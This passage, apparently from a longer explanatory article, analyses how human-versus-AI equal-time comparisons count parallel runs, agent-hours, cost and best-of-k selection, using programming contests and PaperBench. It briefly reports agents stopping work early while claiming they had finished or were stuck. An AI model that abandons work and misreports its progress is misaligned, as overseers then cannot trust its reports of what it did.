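# Parallel AI Copies and Serial Human Time in Equal-Time Comparisons

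## Four ways to match an AI against eight human hours

In an equal-time comparison, a person and an AI system work on the same task for the same length of time, and a grader compares the results. Researchers run these tests to learn how well AI systems do the work of engineers, programmers and scientists. The AI system is usually an agent, which is a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) inside software that lets it write and run code, read the output and try again, often for hours without help.

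A person who works from nine to five has worked eight hours in sequence, and she can use in the fourth hour what she learned in the third. The people running an AI agent can start one copy at nine, or two hundred. By five, each of the two hundred copies has worked eight hours, for a total of 1,600. The statement that both sides had "eight hours" could therefore describe either eight or 1,600 hours of AI work, and which side does better can depend on which it is.

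A run, or copy, is one instance of an agent working on a task from start to finish. Clock time is the time that passes while the work is done, however many copies or people are working. Agent-hours are the total hours worked by all copies, and person-hours are the total hours worked by all people. The two hundred copies above took eight hours of clock time and 1,600 agent-hours.

Hours worked can fall well short of hours allowed. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one chip to train a language model for a given test, but *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, reports that several models stopped on their own after two to four hours on average. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also publishes "time horizons" in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, explains that a horizon measures the length of a task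 by the time people need for it, not by how long the agent worked. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might take forty minutes to finish a task that takes people eight hours.

### Serial work inside a run, parallel work between runs

A language model writes in tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. It computes each token from all the tokens before it, so it must produce them one at a time. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that, on early-2024 hardware, a large model might need 200 matrix multiplications in a row per token, each taking about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. These speeds are out of date, but the steps must still happen in sequence. In the same 20 milliseconds, the chip can also advance many other runs by one token each, because those runs don't depend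 on this one's output. Extra chips therefore make it much easier to add runs than to speed one up.

The same distinction applies to whole jobs. Some steps have to wait for the output of earlier ones, while others can run at the same time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the critical path as the longest path through the steps, measured by execution time. With enough workers, the length of this path is the job's clock time. Cost adds up over every step, whether or not it is on the path. Suppose a job starts with an hour of planning, continues with five independent pieces of two hours each, and ends with an hour of putting the pieces together. One worker needs twelve hours. Five workers need four hours, the length of the critical path, and adding a sixth would not shorten the job. The five still work twelve hours in total.

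Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, measure this for agents that operate desktop computers with mouse and keyboard. Their system works in rounds. They take the largest number of steps by any one worker in each round and add these up to get the critical-path steps. The degree of parallelism is the total number of steps by all workers divided by the critical-path steps. It is 1 if the work went strictly in order and 5 if five workers were equally busy throughout. (In the twelve-hour job above it would be 12/4, or 3.) How much of a task could run in parallel depended mainly on which steps relied on others, and much less on whether the task concerned shopping, files or web search. Spare workers had nothing to do on tasks whose steps had to be done one after another.

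A model's "thinking" on a single problem can also be measured by waiting time or by total compute. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, use a token budget for each. The sequential budget approximates waiting time by counting only the tokens on the path to the accepted answer. The total budget approximates compute by counting every token, including those in discarded drafts. In one of their set-ups, the model writes eight drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary, writes four new drafts from the summary, condenses again and writes one answer. Counting the answer as a draft, the total budget includes all thirteen drafts and the sequential budget includes three, one from each round.

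### The four matching rules

Let T be the number of hours the person works. There are four ways to decide what the AI side gets.

- Under one-run matching, one person works for T hours against one AI run of T hours. The question is whether a single copy does as well as a single person in the same working time.
- Under same-clock matching, one person works for T hours against k AI runs of T hours each, side by side. The question is who has the better result when the deadline arrives.
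- Under equal-hours matching, one person works for T hours against AI runs whose hours add up to T: one run of eight hours, two of four, sixteen of half an hour. The question is who gets more out of an hour of work.
- Under equal-cost matching, both sides may spend the same money, counting wages, tokens and the computing that experiments use. The question is which of the two a buyer should pay for.

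A single eight-hour run satisfies both one-run and equal-hours matching, but eight hours split across several runs satisfy only equal-hours matching. Same-clock matching allows any number of parallel copies, k, so readers learn little from a claim that an AI system wins "on the same clock" unless they also know k.

The rules apply to the human side too. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, comes close to one-run matching. Two people attempted each task separately under a soft limit of four hours, and the agent's score was the mean of three successful runs. Neither side was consistently ahead. The agent trailed the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, but this compares the better of two people, with eight person-hours between them, to an average run. Using the same data to compare the better of two people with the better of two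 runs would be fairer and could give a different result.

One-run matching has its own weakness, because software can make many runs look like one. In most of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, an agent can see its score while it works. As joelbkr points out, a simple controlling program could make several short attempts in sequence and submit the highest-scoring one as the product of one long run. This would change the number of runs counted without changing the total hours or the bill.

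### Why equal compute comes down to equal money

A fifth rule, requiring both sides to do the same amount of computing, would work well enough for comparing two AI systems but not for comparing an AI with a person, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and examined four methods of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's performance. The method he trusted most gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These figures estimate what would suffice for a computer with the right software, not the amount a brain uses. Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is a clear notion, and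 compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge.

That range is far too wide for a matching rule. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* takes the middle figure, 10¹⁵, and notes that it is about the capacity of one H100, a chip widely used for AI. On that figure, a person's eight hours would give the AI side one H100 for eight hours. At the top of Carlsmith's range the AI side would get a hundred chips, and at the bottom a hundredth of one. It could therefore do ten thousand times as many runs at one end as at the other, which is enough to decide almost any contest.

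So in practice researchers equalise something they can measure on both sides. One option is the hardware for experiments. If the task is to speed up a training program, the person and the agent both need chips to test their ideas, and each side can get the same number for the same hours. This requirement restricts same-clock matching. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and on the seven that need a graphics chip, each run has one to itself throughout. Eight parallel runs therefore use eight chips, which gives the AI side eight times as many workers and eight times as many chips as a person with one chip. If the eight copies had to share one chip, they would spend part of the day waiting to use it.

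The other way is to match the AI and the human on cost. METR (2026) converts labour, tokens and experiments to dollars, with labour at $150 an hour, and looks for the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The argument for this is that an AI developer compares dollar costs when it chooses between hiring a researcher and running more agents. joelbkr likewise thinks all-in cost is the right basis of comparison for economic questions, rather than the number of attempts or clock time.

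Prices also show how much the rules can differ. The median time limit in *OWE-Bench* is eight hours, and one attempt cost on average $105 with Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest score, $235 with GPT-6 Astra and $1.37 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Eight hours of a person's work cost $1,200 at METR's rate, enough for eleven attempts by the first model, five by the second and more than 800 by the third, though the prices per attempt exclude the hardware for experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used METR's data to compare the cost of a successful run with the cost of a person doing the same task. At the task length where a model succeeds half the time, it estimates that the run costs roughly 3% as much as the person, so one person's wages would buy about thirty runs.

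Equal-cost matching also has weaknesses. Wages vary widely between people, token list prices change within months, and the cost of experiments depends on how efficiently the agent runs them. Any report of an equal-cost result should therefore include the wages and prices used.

### Best-of-k and the selector

When the AI has more than one run, evaluators must decide which result counts. They usually use best-of-k, the score of the best of k independent runs.

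Researchers seldom measure it by starting k fresh runs again and again. They collect a pool of L runs, take every possible group of k from the pool, note the best score in each group and average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the formula. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as v(1), v(2), …, v(L), and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Then

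expected best of k = the sum, for i from k to L, of v(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1), divided by C(L, k).

The reasoning is short. A run with rank i is the best of its group exactly when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, and there are C(i − 1, k − 1) such groups. Each score therefore gets a weight equal to the number of groups it wins. (Ties change nothing, since tied runs contribute the same score.)

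For scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, with k = 2, there are ten pairs. The higher score is 4 in one pair, 5 in two, 7 in three and 9 in four, so the expected best is (4 + 10 + 21 + 36)/10 = 7.1. The same pool gives 5.4 for one run (the average), 8.0 for three, 8.6 for four and 9 for five. Each further run adds less, and with large numbers of copies the curve can become nearly flat. The last value is less reliable than the others because when k equals L there is only one group, so the estimate is just the highest score observed.

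All of the gain comes from differences between the runs' scores. If all five had scored 5.4, the best score would be 5.4 no matter how many runs we compared.

A best-of-k score also depends on the selector, the method used to pick the best run. The selector may be the final grader, a score visible during the work, or the agent's own judgment. Using the final grader gives the AI help that the person did not have, because the grader scores every copy's work and keeps the best, while she had to choose which version to submit before it was graded. The score then measures the best run produced, which can be better than the run anyone could have identified as best before grading. On *OWE-Bench*, choosing among eight attempts by their scores on practice cases yields about half the gain of choosing with the final grader.

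Selection also takes time. Wang (2026) observes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a hardware design agent can produce more variants than engineers or checking tools can inspect, in which case candidates increase while accepted changes decrease. Under same-clock matching, selection must finish before the deadline, so it belongs on the critical path.

Sometimes another model reads the k results and writes a combined answer. The formula above then no longer applies directly, because each group of k results needs its own combined answer. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses eight runs per problem, which gives 70 possible groups of four. Each group would need a separate call to the model, so the paper tests at most three groups of each size. Its averages are therefore less precise than a true best-of-k from the same pool.

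### One invented example under all four rules

The numbers that follow are invented. The five eight-hour scores come from Wang and colleagues, who use them to illustrate their formula. The person, the shorter runs and the prices were made up for this example.

A person works on a task for eight hours and scores 6. Five eight-hour AI runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and five four-hour runs score 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The person costs $150 an hour and an AI copy costs $20 an hour, experiments included. The final grader picks the best run.

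| Rule | AI side | Clock time | Agent-hours | AI cost | AI score | Person's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-run | one eight-hour run | 8 h | 8 | $160 | 5.4 | 6 | person |
| Same-clock, k = 2 | best of two eight-hour runs | 8 h | 16 | $320 | 7.1 | 6 | AI |
| Equal-hours | best of two four-hour runs | 4 h | 8 | $160 | 5.0 | 6 | person |
| Equal-cost | best of five eight-hour runs | 8 h | 40 | $800 | 9 | 6 | AI |

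The person and the agent are the same in every row, yet the lead changes three times between the first row and the last. Under equal-cost matching, the AI side spends $400 less than the $1,200 that the person's day costs. That $400 would pay for two more full runs, which could not make the best result worse.

A single eight-hour run loses to the person on average, but two of the five runs beat her, so a run chosen at random would win two times in five. Of the ten possible pairs of eight-hour runs, seven contain at least one that beats her. None of the four-hour runs scores above 6, so no choice among them could do better than a draw. Whether splitting the hours helps depends on how much a run loses by stopping early. Here it loses too much, since the average falls from 5.4 to 3.8 and a second attempt recovers only 1.2 points.

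Two of the verdicts are also fragile. When both sides get the same clock time, the person leads a single run by 0.6 points, and a second run adds 1.7 points to the AI side's average. A selector that kept half of that gain would leave the AI side barely ahead, at 6.25 to 6.0, and one that kept less than about 35% would put the person back in front. Under equal-cost matching, the result depends on the price of a copy. Above $75 an hour, the person's $1,200 no longer buys two full runs, and a single run loses. A token bill would rarely come to that much, but a copy that keeps several expensive chips busy all day could cost that much.

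### Counting the hours of a person who runs several sessions

The comparisons so far assume that the person works alone. Many programmers now work with agents, often several at once, which makes even the human hours ambiguous. An hour spent supervising three sessions could count as one hour of work or three.

In a February 2026 note, METR counts a person's time once even when they work with several agents in parallel. The note covers 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven members of METR's technical staff used Claude Code, a programming agent. METR divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it, regardless of how many sessions they typed into. If someone writes to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10, that is ten person-minutes, and if all three agents were busy throughout, it is thirty agent-minutes.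 To analyze single sessions, METR assigns 10/n minutes to each of the n sessions in a window, so the total is still ten.

The choice matters because METR divides by these hours to estimate a "time savings factor". The factor is the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, as judged by a language model, divided by the time the person spent working with AI. Counting the three sessions separately would triple the denominator and cut the factor to a third. Without separate counting, the factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest value, 11.6, averaged 2.7 active agents at a time, including helpers that agents started themselves, while the person with the lowest, 2.1, averaged 1.07. METR does not claim that the extra agents caused the difference. It regards the factors as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people give agents work they would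 otherwise have left undone.

METR counts the person's attention, but only when it produces a typed message. An agent that works alone for two hours adds two agent-hours and no person-time. If the person spends fifteen minutes reading the agent's output without replying, that might also add no person-time, even though she was working.

A time limit on an assisted person caps the human hours but not the agent-hours. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use Claude Code during their four hours, so someone who kept three sessions busy throughout would have used twelve agent-hours in an attempt recorded as human.

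## Programming contests with fifty submissions or ten thousand

Programming contests are a common example of same-clock matching. All entrants get the same problems at the same moment and stop when time runs out. An automatic judge runs each submitted program against hidden tests. Some contests also cap the number of programs an entrant may submit, and this cap determined whether one OpenAI system finished in the middle of the field or reached a gold-medal score.

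That system, o1-ioi, took part in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students compete as individuals. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it competed under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem is worth 100 points, spread over subtasks. An easy subtask might use only small inputs, so that a slow program passes, while the full problem needs a fast one. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask across submissions. A failed submission uses up one of the fifty but doesn't lower their score, so both students and AI can use the official judge as a selector.

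### From thousands of programs to fifty submissions

OpenAI's o1 model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems to make o1-ioi. OpenAI also wrote software to choose among o1-ioi's programs, because the model produced far more of them than it could submit.

The software first made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out everything about the other subtasks, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each version. (In its account of the contest itself, OpenAI puts the figure at 10,000 per problem. That would mean 60,000 programs in all, and 10,000 per subtask would mean several times as many.)

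Many programs in such a pool differ in their text but do the same thing. To group them, the model wrote small programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The software kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, collected 256 inputs per subtask and ran every candidate on them. Programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 went into one cluster. If one program in a cluster is wrong, the others probably are too, so submitting a second program from the same cluster is likely to waste a submission.

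The software then ranked the clusters. It scored each program using a function learned in training, errors on the generated inputs, and failures on the public tests, the few examples that every contestant can see. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from that cluster. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating the submission process on problems from previous Olympiads.

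The software then submitted up to 50 programs. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. Once a program earned full marks on a subtask, the software stopped working on that subtask. For any harder subtask that included the solved one, it then dropped every candidate whose outputs differed from the solution's.

With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. A gold medal required about 360. OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, and the score rose to 362.14.

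| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score | Distance from gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random (average) | 156 | about 204 below |
| o1-ioi | 50 | clustering and ranking | 213 | about 147 below |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 | about 2 above |
| o3 | 50 | most computing, out of 1,024 | 395.64 | about 36 above |

### Why the same model lands on both sides of the line

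With 10,000 submissions, the pool only needs to contain a correct program, because the judge will identify it. With 50, the software must first narrow the pool to a set that includes a correct program. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 10,000 programs for a subtask are correct. Fifty programs drawn at random would include at least one of the ten about 5% of the time. If the fifty submissions were split evenly across five subtasks, the chance for each subtask would fall to about 1%.

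OpenAI's selection scored 57 points more than random choice, only 28% of the 206-point gap between random choice and submitting everything. The other 149 points came from programs that o1-ioi could write but the selection software failed to pick out.

A selector also raised o1-ioi's rating in simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the entrants, without any change to the model. The rating was 1807 at first, better than 93% of competitors. Rejecting every program that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, in the 98th percentile.

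Selection can also fail unpredictably. On Codeforces, OpenAI let its later model o3 make ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,162 programs. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have solved it about one time in twenty, but the ranking put a correct program first. On another, seven were correct, but none was among the ten submitted.

The fair score to compare with the students' scores is 213 points, because o1-ioi earned it under the students' rules. No student could use 10,000 submissions, because sending one a minute, the limit at the 2026 Olympiad, would take almost seven days for a single problem. But a company that already has a complete set of tests could run all 10,000 programs itself, and for that company the score of 362 points is the better guide.

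OpenAI gives no score for submitting a single program per problem. A single program could not average more than the 156 points that fifty random ones scored, so a gold medallist would be well ahead of it. OpenAI published neither the running time of the samples nor their cost, so people and the model cannot be compared at equal hours or equal cost.

### o3 under the students' limit

After the event, OpenAI ran o3 on the same six problems, again with 50 submissions per problem. This time it made no separate versions for the subtasks and did no clustering. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most compute to write, for a score of 395.64.

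Such a crude rule could work because o3 did much of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs before answering. This testing was part of the serial work inside each run, whereas for o1-ioi separate software had done it after the model finished.

The score still took about a thousand runs per problem. OpenAI doesn't report what o3 would have scored with one submission, or with all 1,024, so it is unclear how much of the 183-point gain over o1-ioi came from writing better programs and how much from choosing better among them.

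### Contests that fixed the clock and little else

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team had three people, one shared computer and five hours for twelve problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scoring rules, under which a problem counts as solved only if a program passes every hidden test. Each wrong submission before that adds 20 minutes to the team's total time, but this time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

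Wrong submissions therefore matter little to an entrant who cares only about the number of problems solved. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later Nvidia model solved ten of the twelve problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. A team that solved a problem on its hundredth submission would receive 33 hours of penalty time in a five-hour contest, but the problem would still count as solved.

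OpenAI's ICPC entry needed very few attempts. It solved all twelve problems, while the best of the 139 human teams solved eleven and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) and a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Rohaninejad explains that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct on eleven problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth.

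The statement does not give the number of solutions behind each choice, or the number of chips. Two models were writing solutions, so there were presumably at least two runs per problem, but there could have been twenty thousand. Each human team had fifteen person-hours and only one member could type at a time, while the AI's copies had no comparable limits.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites the world's highest-ranked programmers to its annual World Tour Finals. Problems in the heuristic division have no exact answer to find, so entrants try to score as high as they can in the time allowed. In 2025 an OpenAI model worked on the problem for ten hours without human help and came second to Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho). GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin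 of 9.5%. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not reveal which model it had used, as The Decoder noted in *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The reports of the match do not give the number of copies used.

The missing number matters less here than at the ICPC, because if Psyho beat the best of many copies, he would very probably have beaten a single copy too.

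An AI system's finishing time depends partly on how many chips its owner has. In its paper on o1-ioi and o3, OpenAI calls parallel thinking an innate advantage over people, because a model can attempt every problem at once. On a large enough cluster, making a thousand attempts and choosing among them takes barely longer than the slowest attempt. Codeforces rewards speed, so OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving o3 the median score of people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts.

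### What a result under contest time certifies

Organisers have treated the AI entries as valid runs under contest rules while keeping them apart from the human ranking. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* reports that the AI systems at the ICPC did not technically compete alongside the teams but followed the contest's rules under supervision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI's system received the same problem file as the teams and sent its answers to an official judge. The organisers can therefore vouch that correct programs arrived before the deadline. But the judge never receives the discarded drafts, so organisers can't tell from its records how many copies ran or what they cost.

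A defender of the AI results can reply that contests have only ever limited time and submissions, not how much thinking a contestant does. A student who thinks twice as fast as her neighbour gets the same amount of time, and organisers don't ask how many ideas she rejected. On this view, an AI that does more thinking in the same hours has competed well.

The reply is right about what happens inside one person's head, but contests also limit the number of people. An IOI contestant must work alone, and an ICPC team has three members. These rules restrict how much thinking can go into a human entry, and the AI entries had no equivalent restriction. A win under these conditions is good evidence that an AI developer can produce better answers by the deadline, but weak evidence that one copy of the AI is better than one person.

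### The contests since then

People have lost most of these contests since the 2025 finals. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. CNews, in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), puts the cost of its calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at about $1,300. The agent had the same four hours as everyone else, but it cost more than twice the $600 that one person's time would cost at METR's rate of $150 an hour. At that rate, $1,300 would pay for eight hours and forty minutes of a person's work. In earlier contests the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd, and its overall rating corresponded to about 66th place among active users.

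OpenAI won both divisions at the 2026 AtCoder finals. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Contestants had to arrange mirrors and other parts on a grid to produce a hundred different brightness levels. After two days the AI's score was about seven times that of the best person, according to *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* by the Korean data journalist 안. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

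The algorithm division lasted seven hours and had five problems with exact answers. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. It needed about three hours for the fourth problem, and nearly six hours and five wrong submissions for the fifth, so it would have left one problem unsolved in a four-hour contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness to scale compute at test time", but he did not say how far the harness scaled compute.

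Nvidia disclosed far more about its run on the 2026 IOI problems. Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the official contest, with two five-hour sessions, no internet and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold line of 361.12. The best of nearly 400 students, identified as Xu Qiwen in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), scored 498.27. The IOI did not supervise the Nvidia run or include it in the rankings. Five later runs with a more general version of the method averaged 521.72, but the lowest score, 495.0, was below Xu's.

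The method combines parallel and serial work. In each of five rounds the model writes hundreds of programs for a problem, software picks ten, and the judge's scores on those ten guide the next round. Over the whole contest that came to about 1,800 programs per problem. Tests on the 2025 problems, where the gold line was 438.3, show what each part contributed to a general version of the system:

| Attempts on the 2025 problems | Average score |
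|---|---|
| one program per problem | 304 |
| 200 programs, 10 submitted | 344 |
| 200 programs, all graded | 505 |
| five rounds of 200 programs, 50 submitted in all | 502 |

Choosing ten programs out of 200 loses about 160 points compared with grading all 200, similar to the loss that kept o1-ioi from gold. Four more rounds with feedback from the judge recover almost all of those points within the limit of 50 submissions. A single program scores far below gold, though it uses far less than ten hours.

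For the live run, Nvidia made each copy worse in order to run more of them, which is sensible when only elapsed time counts. It stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut the score of a single attempt on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum but produced 3.7 times as much text per chip.

The 2026 run used up to 760 GB300 chips at once, so it could have used at most 7,600 chip-hours in ten hours. The true total was probably much smaller. If the programs were as long as those for the 2025 problems and the chips ran at the speed Nvidia had measured, writing them all took roughly 340 chip-hours. Ten hours of a person's time cost $1,500 at METR's rate, and writing the programs would cost the same if each chip-hour cost about $4.40. Ficek and colleagues themselves warn against reading the result as an equal-resource comparison.

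The 2026 ICPC finals were scheduled for 15 to 20 November in Dubai, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*.

An informal test from the same month comes closer to one-run matching. In 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), Chinese journalists gave three AI models a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. The winner solved it 39 minutes after finishing his previous problem. Each model had one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after fifteen and a half. Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off, returned only a command to run a test. The journalists checked the two programs on their own computer against a slow program that could handle only small cases, and never submitted them to the Codeforces judge.

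## Replicating research papers: people with 48 hours, agents with 12

Programming contests usually end within hours, but an expert needs at least several days to replicate a machine-learning paper, which means rebuilding its experiments from the description and checking that the results match. That gives people time to overtake an agent that started faster, so the outcome of the comparison depends heavily on when the researchers end it.

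*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as replication tasks. A person or agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, then writes all the code from scratch, including a script that runs everything. They may browse the web but may not use the authors' own code. Afterward, the OpenAI researchers run the script on a clean machine, so results typed in by hand earn no credit.

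Each paper has a grading rubric, which the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, are each graded pass or fail. Every score higher up is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, if a branch has two parts, one with a weight of 3 and a score of 50% and the other with a weight of 1 and a score of 10%, the branch scores 40%. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score. People and agents don't see the rubric while they work.

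Some requirements ask whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the output matches the paper. Good code that never runs can therefore still earn many points. OpenAI's o3-mini model does the grading for about $66 per attempt, because an expert would need tens of hours. On attempts that experts had also graded, it achieved an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.)

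### Eight people and a timesheet

Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, attempted four of the papers. They made three independent attempts at each paper, and each person attempted only papers they felt confident about replicating. Their instructions were nearly the same as the agents'. Each attempt used one A10 graphics chip, except for four that used a faster A100. The participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so AI may have done some of the "human" work.

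The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours on a timesheet. If an experiment ran overnight while a participant slept, those hours counted too. The agents' time limit likewise included the time their programs were running.

After one week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. One of the four papers has no human result beyond 24 hours. Starace and colleagues' 48-hour figure of 41.4% is therefore the average for the best attempts at the other three papers, which concern simulation-based inference, reinforcement learning and keeping a language model on topic.

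Most of those points came from writing code. By weight, the people met 72.4% of the requirements for correct code, 20.4% of those for running it, and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results.

### Where the curves cross

Each AI model attempted every paper three times, with a limit of 12 hours. Most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or were stuck. The researchers then built a second version of the agent that could not stop early and was prompted to take one small step at a time. This helped o1 but hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The researchers also gave o1 a 36-hour run.

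| Who | Hours | All 20 papers | The three papers with 48-hour human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | up to 12 | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| o1, free to stop | up to 12 | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| o1, unable to stop | 12 | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| o1, unable to stop | 36 | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| people, best of three | 48 | – | 41.4% |

The 12-hour figures in the last column are averages of the run-by-run scores that Starace and colleagues published. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those scores average 19.8% over all 20 papers, slightly below the published 21.0%. Starace and colleagues don't state which o1 runs produced the 26.6%, but it presumably comes from the 36-hour run, because it matches neither the average of the 12-hour runs nor the best of three, 25.6%.

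The researchers graded the long run after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and plotted the scores beside the people's, but didn't print the values. o1 was ahead at first, but it made most of its progress in the first hour and then almost levelled off. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suspect that o1 can write a lot of code quickly but can't work out how to improve it afterwards. The agents' scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average, although the researchers allowed twelve hours.

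On the same three papers, people scored 41.4%, about 1.6 times as high as o1 with 36 hours. Writers often put the human lead at about two to one, as joelbkr does, but that ratio comes from comparing the people's score on those three papers with Claude's 21.0% on all twenty.

### PaperBench under the four matching rules

The headline comparison favors people because they had four times the agents' standard time limit and their score is the best of three attempts, while the agents' scores are averages. The published data allow a partial correction.

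| Rule | AI side | AI score | People's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-run, 12 h | one o1 run | plotted only | plotted only | AI |
| One-run, 36 h | one o1 run | 26.6% | plotted only | people |
| Same-clock, 12 h, k = 3 | best of three o1 runs | 25.6% | plotted only | probably AI |
| Equal-hours, 48 h | best of four 12-hour o1 runs | about 26%, estimated | 41.4% | people |
| Equal-cost | best of eighteen 12-hour o1 runs | about 35%, estimated | 41.4% | people |

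The two one-run rows don't properly match one AI run with one human attempt, because the human curve follows the best of three attempts. Starace and colleagues don't publish the scores of the two people who were stopped after a week. An average participant would have scored lower and overtaken o1 later, if at all.

Matching agents to people on clock time at 48 hours would require several 48-hour agent runs, and there are none. Longer runs would probably not have helped o1 much, since tripling its time from 12 to 36 hours added only 1.6 points across the 20 papers. Clock time is also a strange measure here because the people worked part-time, spreading their 48 hours over weeks in which one machine could have completed dozens of 12-hour runs in sequence.

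Matching the 48 human hours takes four 12-hour AI runs, of which three are published. The fourth would have to raise the AI average by almost 16 points to match the human score, and none of the nine published runs on these papers scored above 37.3%.

The equal-cost estimate needs more assumptions. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, 48 hours of work cost $7,200, and a 12-hour o1 run cost about $400 in model fees. One person's wages would buy eighteen runs, ignoring the cost of chips. Taking the best of three runs instead of a single run added 5.6 points. If every further tripling added the same, eighteen runs would reach about 35%, and matching the people would take about 65 runs, costing $26,000 in total.

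This calculation leaves out the wages for the two abandoned attempts at each paper. If each attempt took 24 hours, the human work cost $14,400, which would pay for 36 AI runs and raise the AI score to about 38%. The people would still score higher, even though the final grader picks the best AI run.

### Whether the agents had enough labour

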